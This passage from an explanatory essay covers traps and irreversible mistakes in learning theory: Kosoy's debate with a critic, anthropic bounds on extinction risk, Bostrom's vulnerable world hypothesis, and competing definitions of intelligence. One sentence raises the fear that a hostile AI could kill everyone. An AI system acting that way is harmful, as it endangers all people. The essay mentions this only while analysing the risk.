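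Kosoy found the critic's principles reasonable. She said that locality, dissipation and the presence of many agents are a special case of the world being effectively reversible for the human species, as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power. With a lasting source of usable energy such as the Sun, people can repair a lot of damage, for example by rebuilding a town after an earthquake. She also suggested allowing permanent changes that stay local, provided there is enough space elsewhere.

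This version explains why ordinary behaviour has rarely been disastrous without assuming that the universe is benign. But the limit on optimisation power excludes the cases that worried the critic most, such as nuclear weapons, which exist because thousands of specialists worked towards a single, very unusual result. Kosoy remarked that her hypothesis does not suggest good odds of surviving advanced AI, though she later called this very speculative. The critic expected the real world to fall outside the class of environments Kosoy wanted to describe, and warned against assuming that an algorithm designed only for that class would be safe to run.

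### What survivors can infer from survival

Both sides reason from the fact that life and humanity have survived, but no one could have observed otherwise. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate risks from observed frequencies will systematically underestimate how likely catastrophes that destroy observers are. This is an *observation selection effect*, because the evidence comes only from places where someone is left to collect it.

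Suppose 1,000 planets with early life each have a 10 per cent chance of a huge impact, and nine impacts in ten prevent intelligent life from arising. On average, 100 planets suffer an impact and 10 of them recover. If observers evolve on those 10 planets and on the 900 that escaped, only about 1.1 per cent of the planets with observers will have an impact in their past. If every impact prevented intelligent life, no observers would find an impact in their own planet's past, whatever the true rate.

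In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas agrees that nobody could find a record of an event that permanently wiped out life on Earth, but disputes that this biases estimates of risk. The estimate depends largely on whether observers count their own existence as evidence. Suppose a world is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that observers are certain to arise if it is safe but have only a 1 per cent chance of arising if it is dangerous. An observer who counts their own existence as evidence will give the safe world a probability of about 99 per cent, while one who takes it for granted will stay at 50 per cent.

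Kosoy's argument from evolution is vulnerable to this problem, since anyone who asks why life has survived must live on a planet where it did. The good safety record of early physics has the same weakness, at least for accidents that would have killed everyone. Records of smaller disasters are more reliable because those disasters leave survivors who can report them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues looked for a bound on natural extinction that would withstand this objection. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which fits fossil data on many groups of species fairly well. The probability of surviving for t years is then

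e^(−μt).

A yearly extinction risk is hard to believe if it would have made humanity's survival very unlikely. Over t = 200,000 years, a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 gives a survival probability of about one in a million, and a risk of 1 in 87,000 gives one in ten. The table shows the yearly risks that give these two probabilities for longer records.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Survival probability of 1 in 10 | Survival probability of 1 in a million |
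|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 22,800 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Risks higher than these would make survival even less likely, so the right-hand column gives nearly certain upper bounds, and the column before it gives tighter but less certain ones. The results are consistent with mammal extinction rates and with how long related human species typically lasted.

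To test for a selection effect, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a step that humans must reach before they can study their own past, such as the origin of language or science. If this step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bounds weaken by less than a factor of two, however low the rate. Suppose human populations typically died out after 1,000 years and science typically took a million years to appear. The few populations that developed science would have done so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find a record far shorter than our 200,000 years.

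The bound fails if the step always takes a fixed time. If science always took exactly 195,000 years to develop, every scientist would find a record at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years would provide any information about the risk. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would then be compatible with the evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible because nearly all biological and cultural processes involve some chance.

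It is less clear that the record of life as a whole would pass this test. The bias grows with the number of steps that must happen in sequence, and the path from the first cells to intelligent animals may have required many. If that path almost always takes billions of years, then the fact that life has lasted that long is only weak evidence about how easily it could have ended. The bound on human extinction is therefore better supported than Kosoy's claim about gene sequences.

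### Dangers that the record leaves out

The bound applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over the past few hundred thousand years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that no similar guarantee exists for risks that earlier humans did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare. They also mention borderline cases, such as a natural disease that spreads further because of modern technology.

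We can infer very little about recent risks from the record because the method bounds only the average rate over the whole period. Suppose the risk of extinction had been 1 per cent in each of the past 80 years. The average over 200,000 years would rise by only 4 in a million, while the tighter of the two bounds for that period is about 12 in a million. Humanity would still have had a 45 per cent chance of surviving those 80 years.

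Killing everyone is nevertheless hard. According to *Extinction of the Human Species*, a review of possible causes, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. This gives Kosoy's premise some support, but the review still treats some potential catastrophes as large enough to be a concern.

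Nick Bostrom's 2019 *vulnerable world hypothesis* challenges the idea that a small group cannot ruin everyone. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

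Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing individuals from doing serious harm and at solving problems that require global cooperation. He defines devastation as an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, so the hypothesis does not require extinction.

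His best-known example changes one fact about physics. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose people could instead release nuclear energy by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Before physicists did the relevant research, nobody could have known that this was impossible. If only one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, that would still be 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. The world would be far more dangerous even though nearly everyone behaved as safely as before.

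Critics object that inventions are not like balls in an urn, because each one can change how dangerous the others are. A vaccine makes a disease less dangerous, for example, so the number of black balls may fall as knowledge grows. Critics also object to the remedies Bostrom considers, which include very extensive surveillance and much stronger global governance. A permanent tyranny with such powers would itself be a trap, a risk Bostrom acknowledges. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

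A long run of harmless inventions does not settle the dispute, because it could mean either that hardly any possible inventions are catastrophic or that people have only recently begun to develop the kinds that are.

### Judging the assumptions by this record

The natural extinction bound is the best evidence that traps are rare for at least one baseline policy, the way early humans lived. Their record includes any risks they created for themselves, such as those from fire or hunting. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, their chance of extinction was about 0.11 per cent per century. If an agent makes no century-long history more than 20 times as likely as this baseline does, its risk over a century is at most 2.3 per cent. But early humans never enriched uranium, so the ratio for that action is infinite and the bound doesn't limit its risk. The bound also covers only global damage, and local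 ruin has been common throughout the history of life.

Short physical laws explain a wide range of events, which supports giving simpler worlds more weight but does not show that simple worlds are safe. A world in which industry had chosen bromine would be about as simple as this one, and a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make might be too. Kosoy expected evolution to have given animals a prior that is short, assigns a high probability to the real environment and is approximately learnable. But evolution could select for these properties only in environments where animals had lived.

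The ozone case fits the idea of hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Molina and Rowland recognised the danger without a complete model of the atmosphere. But early models left out the reactions on polar cloud surfaces that turned out to cause the Antarctic hole, so they did not give a reliable limit on the damage.

CFCs also produced a visible sign before the damage became global, which fits the assumption about warning signs. But people can study only the dangers they survived, so such cases look more typical than they are. Suppose many civilisations each face one deadly danger, and half of these dangers give warning. If 90 per cent of the civilisations that get a warning survive, but only 10 per cent of the others do, then 90 per cent of the survivors will remember a warning, and they might conclude that nearly all deadly dangers give one.

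The assumption that environments share rules is best supported when those rules are physical laws. The evidence for these laws comes from repeated experiments rather than survival, and it extends to actions nobody has taken yet. Physicists could therefore use laboratory measurements to judge whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. People may still misjudge a new device because they know the rules only in part, as happened with the Castle Bravo nuclear test. Physical laws help even less when the danger depends on human decisions, such as how the next leader to acquire nuclear weapons will behave in a crisis.

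## Defining intelligence by effectiveness when traps exist

Kosoy asked what a theory must assume about the world to define intelligence by effectiveness. An older definition seems to need no such assumption because it averages an agent's performance over all possible worlds, so no single world has to be favourable.

### Averaging over possible worlds

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known definition of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

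Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum runs over the computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior, which halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises this sum.

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward, with no discount factor, because for any fixed discount factor some tasks require the agent to look further ahead than it allows. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1. Early mistakes can therefore lose much of the available reward. Suppose a panel lets the agent press again, and the good button gives a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. A wrong first press then loses half of the total possible reward, even if the agent switches buttons immediately, whereas the same mistake loses nothing in the long-horizon limit.

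The measure favors general ability over skill at a single task. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it can do only one complicated thing. A crude program that records which actions have led to high reward and usually repeats the best one scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

*Universal Intelligence* also gives an example of bad luck. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player has learned to say "Yes". But in round 13, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes". A less intelligent player who has noticed no pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the more intelligent answer, because it was more likely to succeed given what the player knew.

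Their formula gives the same answer if the gun takes enough bits to describe. With 20 extra bits, the world with the gun has about a millionth of the ordinary world's weight. Refusing the thirteenth note loses 5 per cent of the money in the ordinary world, and that loss far outweighs a one-in-a-million chance of being shot, at least when no world can be worth more than 1.

### Whose average?

The weights have drawn several objections. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that about 16 environments, with descriptions of at most four bits, would carry about 95 per cent of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that need 100 bits or fewer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)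 supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

Even someone who accepts Occam's razor has to choose a reference machine, the universal computer used to measure description length. This choice can greatly change an agent's score, although Legg and Hutter thought it mattered little.

Leike and Hutter use a version of the two-button panel to show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of machine. They take an AIXI agent built for one machine and find the first action it would choose. They then describe an environment where that action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, and choose a second machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. On that machine, the AIXI agent scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.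 They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

In this construction, one irreversible choice decides the whole score. If a countable class of environments is learnable, the weights stop mattering in the long-horizon limit, because the Bayes-optimal policy learns the class under any prior that gives every environment some weight. If the panel lets the agent press again, an agent that starts out 99.9 per cent confident in the wrong button loses only the first reward. The weights can affect how fast an agent learns, but they can determine its final success only where learning fails. A definition based on success in each environment of a learnable class would therefore also remove much of the subjectivity that Leike and Hutter object to.

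*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that the measure depends on a choice of goal. Legg and Hutter make the reward part of what the agent observes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this very restrictive, since an agent may care about things it never observes, such as how many people have malaria.

### Success in each world

The alternative is to call a learning method intelligent, relative to a class of environments, if its regret vanishes in all of them. This definition needs no weights, but someone has to choose the class. Suppose the class contains the ordinary game with the banknotes and the game with a gun in round 13. A player can do well in both by refusing the note in round 13, which would cost almost nothing in a much longer game. If the gun could appear in any round, the player would have to refuse every note. If the class also contains games in which the questioner shoots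 people for saying "No", no player can do well in all of them.

Kosoy still wants success in each world, partly because a good average over many worlds does not explain success in the actual one. For example, people who fear that a hostile AI would kill everyone fear that it would succeed in this universe, not just in most imaginary ones.

Another reason is that intelligent agents outcompete agents that rely on instinct. Suppose animals live among ten panels, each with one good button and one bad one, which they may press repeatedly. Which button is good varies from place to place, so there are 1,024 possible combinations. An animal with a fixed set of choices gets all ten right in only one combination, while an animal that learns loses at most ten early rewards in any of them. The learner's advantage is easy to explain if learning works in every such place. If learning only worked well on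 average, the animal might still do badly in the places where it actually lives.

Kosoy's third reason is that people whose ancestors evolved to forage can design rockets. She argues that if intelligence is a simple algorithm that solves problems across some broad natural domain, trial and error on foraging had a reasonable chance of finding it. If intelligence is instead a collection of unrelated algorithms for particular problems, foragers would be about as likely to land on the Moon as a random program would be to solve all the problems involved. A commentator suggested a third possibility, that intelligence consists of many innovations that each help a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. Kosoy found this plausible, but thought that only a few of those innovations would matter for the kind of performance that regret bounds describe.

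### The evolved-prior reply

The critic of Kosoy's optimistic prior replied that evolution could explain human success without any per-environment guarantee. Evolution selects, from many priors, those that work in the actual world. An animal could be something like a practical version of AIXI, with a prior that suits its surroundings but would fail in many others.

This explains success at foraging better than success at rocketry. Suppose evolution tries a million simple priors, of which one in 1,000 is good for foraging and one in 1,000 is good for engineering. If the two are unrelated, selection for foraging leaves about 1,000 priors, and only about one of these is also good for engineering. Selection for foraging would then produce good engineers only by luck, unless the two tasks have something in common that makes the same priors work for both.

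However, one lucky case may not need much explanation. Thousands of mammal species had to find food, and only humans have built rockets and wondered why they could. Among that many species, a one-in-a-thousand coincidence is likely to happen somewhere. Kosoy's argument is stronger if it relies on the variety of skills people have learned, from algebra to surgery, since each unrelated skill would require another coincidence.

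The critic eventually agreed that part of the puzzle remains. Evolution can find a simple prior that does well in this universe only if one exists, and Bayesian theory does not explain why one should. If physics is simple, an agent with unlimited computing power could start out knowing it, but the critic knew of no similar argument for agents with limited computing power.

They still disagreed about what to do. The critic would keep both two-button environments in the class, give up the guarantee, and use an agent with a fixed prior. Learning theory might help researchers choose that prior, but the critic did not expect it to produce an algorithm that anyone should trust with the future of civilisation.

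### A test without dead ends

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that any person, animal or machine could take. Their anytime intelligence test adjusts the difficulty of its environments to the examinee, and the examiner can stop it at any point and get a score. Because the test has to work with a small sample, they leave out environments that would reveal little about the examinee.

One of their rules deals with traps by requiring every environment to be *reward-sensitive*. Whatever the agent has done so far, it must still be able to choose between at least two courses of action, each at most n steps long, that lead to different total rewards. This excludes heavens and hells where the agent's actions no longer affect its reward, and so excludes both versions of the two-button panel. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe the rule as practical, since an examiner learns nothing by watching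 an agent whose actions have no effect.

They did not go as far as requiring recoverability, because many real environments give no second chance. They also thought that agents which always get one tend to become greedier and less reflective. Their environments may therefore have doors that the agent can never go back through, as long as its actions still affect its rewards on the other side.

A second rule excludes environments that are generally unfavorable or favorable. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0.

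These rules still permit traps. Suppose one button leads to a good room and the other to a bad room, and the agent can never leave the room it enters. Each room has two levers, which give rewards of 0.9 and 1 in the good room and −1 and −0.9 in the bad one. The agent's actions always affect its reward, and a random agent averages 0, so the environment satisfies both rules. But an agent that cannot tell which button is good has the same problem as it did with the original panel. If its class contains this environment and its mirror image, its regret is at least 0.475 in one of them, after rescaling rewards to run from 0 to 1, compared with a bound of 0.5 for the original panel.

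The first rule does exclude death, because a dead agent can't affect its rewards. The test can therefore measure how well an agent avoids bad rooms, but not how well it avoids being killed. The rule also excludes any success that leaves the agent with nothing to do. Even some positions in draughts break the rule, because every move loses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest changing the score so that losing in 45 moves is better than losing in 25, but this works only if the agent can still affect something.

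The test is also more forgiving than life because it averages scores over many separate environments. An agent that averages 1 in nineteen environments and −1 in the twentieth scores 0.9 overall, but it would score −1 if the twentieth were its only environment. Excluding dead ends is reasonable for comparing examinees, but it cannot explain how intelligent agents succeed in a world that contains dead ends.

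### Weaker benchmarks as definitions

If the class of environments has to include fatal mistakes that no agent can foresee, one can ask for less than vanishing regret. Each weaker standard implies a different definition of intelligence. All of them measure a policy by its expected value, so losing a fair gamble does not count against an agent. They differ in how they rate agents that are ruined because they did not know which environment they were in, like the player who says "Yes" in round 13.

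| Standard | What it assumes | Is the player who was shot still intelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing regret in each environment | The true world belongs to a learnable class | No, if the game with the gun is in the class |
| Nearly Bayes-optimal value | The chosen prior suits the world | Yes, if that prior made the gun unlikely enough |
| Low regret relative to a baseline or adviser | The baseline or adviser is safe in the true world | Only if the baseline or adviser would probably have said "Yes" too |
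| Low regret expected under the agent's own beliefs | Those beliefs are reasonable | Yes, if the player thought the gun unlikely enough |
| Nearly the best worst-case value | The true world belongs to the set that the hypothesis describes | No, if the set included the gun and refusing was known to be safe |

The standard of nearly Bayes-optimal value is the closest to the Legg–Hutter measure and penalizes agents least for bad luck. Since exact Bayes-optimal planning is intractable when there are traps, Kosoy has proposed comparing a practical algorithm with the Bayes-optimal policy. The algorithm should guarantee some minimum value relative to that policy, with a proof that no efficient algorithm can do much better. It should do about as well as ordinary learning algorithms in worlds without traps, and small traps should reduce its value only slightly. She offered only speculations about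 how to build such an algorithm.

As a definition of intelligence, this standard has the same weakness as the prior it uses. The agent that never lifts its arm for fear of hell is Bayes-optimal under a paranoid prior, so it would count as perfectly intelligent even in a world where lifting the arm is harmless and everyone else does it.

Kosoy prefers to explain why intelligence works in the real world by measuring regret relative to a baseline or adviser. Individual people get their baseline from what others have taught them, while civilisation got its baseline partly from inborn instincts and partly from the difficulty of causing global damage by accident.

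The standard makes an agent's intelligence relative to its adviser. An agent that copies a dull adviser exactly has no regret, although nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. Measuring regret against the best policy that can safely be reached from the baseline is more demanding. If the baseline earns 0.5 and the best reachable policy earns 0.7, an agent that only copies the baseline has a regret of 0.2. But if the baseline leads into a trap that no permitted departure can avoid, an agent that follows it into the trap still has no regret.

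**Regret expected under the agent's own beliefs.** If b(μ) is the probability that the agent gives to environment μ, this standard requires

Σ b(μ) · Reg(π, μ)

to be small. Kosoy suggests a bound of this kind, which she calls subjective, as a certificate of safety. It can tell an agent when not to act. An agent that considers both buttons equally likely to be good expects a regret of 0.5 whichever it presses, so it knows that the situation is dangerous.

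Defining intelligence by an agent's own expected regret favours overconfidence. An agent that is 99.9 per cent sure of button A, for no reason, expects a regret of only 0.001. It would count as far more intelligent than the agent that expects 0.5, although both have the same evidence. The definition would need a separate rule about which beliefs the evidence supports, which again means choosing a prior.

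**Worst-case value.** An agent meets this standard if it gets nearly the highest value it can guarantee given a partial description of the world. If that description leaves open which button on the two-button panel is good, an agent that tosses a coin counts as intelligent even if it ends up in hell, but one that always presses A does not, even if A leads to heaven.

This standard separates intelligence from luck more clearly than the others, but it is very easy to meet when the description is vague. For example, every agent counts as intelligent under the hypothesis that anything may happen.

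### The circularity objection

If we define intelligence as success in a class of environments, we can make any agent count as intelligent by choosing the class to suit it. For any policy π, we can collect all the environments in which π is the best policy, and π has zero regret in each of them. By this standard, a stone is perfectly intelligent in the class of environments where doing nothing is best. When the class is chosen so that the agent succeeds, the claim that intelligent agents succeed in it is true by definition and tells us nothing more.

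The objection also applies to averages, since the right choice of reference machine can give almost any agent a nearly perfect score. Allowing any goal causes a similar problem because, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, any policy is optimal for an agent whose only goal is to follow exactly that policy.

Keeping all computable environments in the class does not help either. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in that class, so no policy can improve on another in some environments without doing worse in others. For any rival policy, there is an environment that sends the rival to hell and the original policy to heaven once the two act differently. Because such traps make every policy Pareto optimal, a definition meant to distinguish good policies from bad ones has to restrict the class or weight its members.

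A restriction has content if someone can state it without mentioning the agent and check it without relying on the agent's success. "Physical laws are the same everywhere" meets this condition because it describes the world, and experimenters can test it with pendulums and telescopes. "The world contains no traps that people would fall into" fails the condition because the main evidence is that people have survived, which is what the definition was supposed to explain.

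The class must also be varied enough that some agents fail in it. The 1,024 arrangements of ten panels are varied enough, since an animal that learns does well in all of them, while an animal with fixed choices does well in only a few. A class with one arrangement is not, because an animal with the right fixed choices would do as well as one that learns.

Researchers could find further support by choosing a class of environments based only on what they know about the surroundings of early humans, then testing whether it correctly predicts which later tasks people can learn. People's failures would be as informative as their successes. For example, if the class assumes that dangers give warning, people should do noticeably worse in fields where the first mistake is fatal and nothing similar happens beforehand. A class fitted to human success after the fact would not predict this pattern.

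Independent evidence for a restriction does not prove that the restriction makes the class learnable. The critic offered symmetric and local physical laws as a starting point but acknowledged having no elegant theory of how they help. These laws cannot be enough by themselves, because an engineer could build a panel on which button A is fatal or one on which button B is fatal, and both would obey the same laws. An agent that knew the laws perfectly would still have to see the wiring, or know something about the engineer, before it could choose between the buttons.
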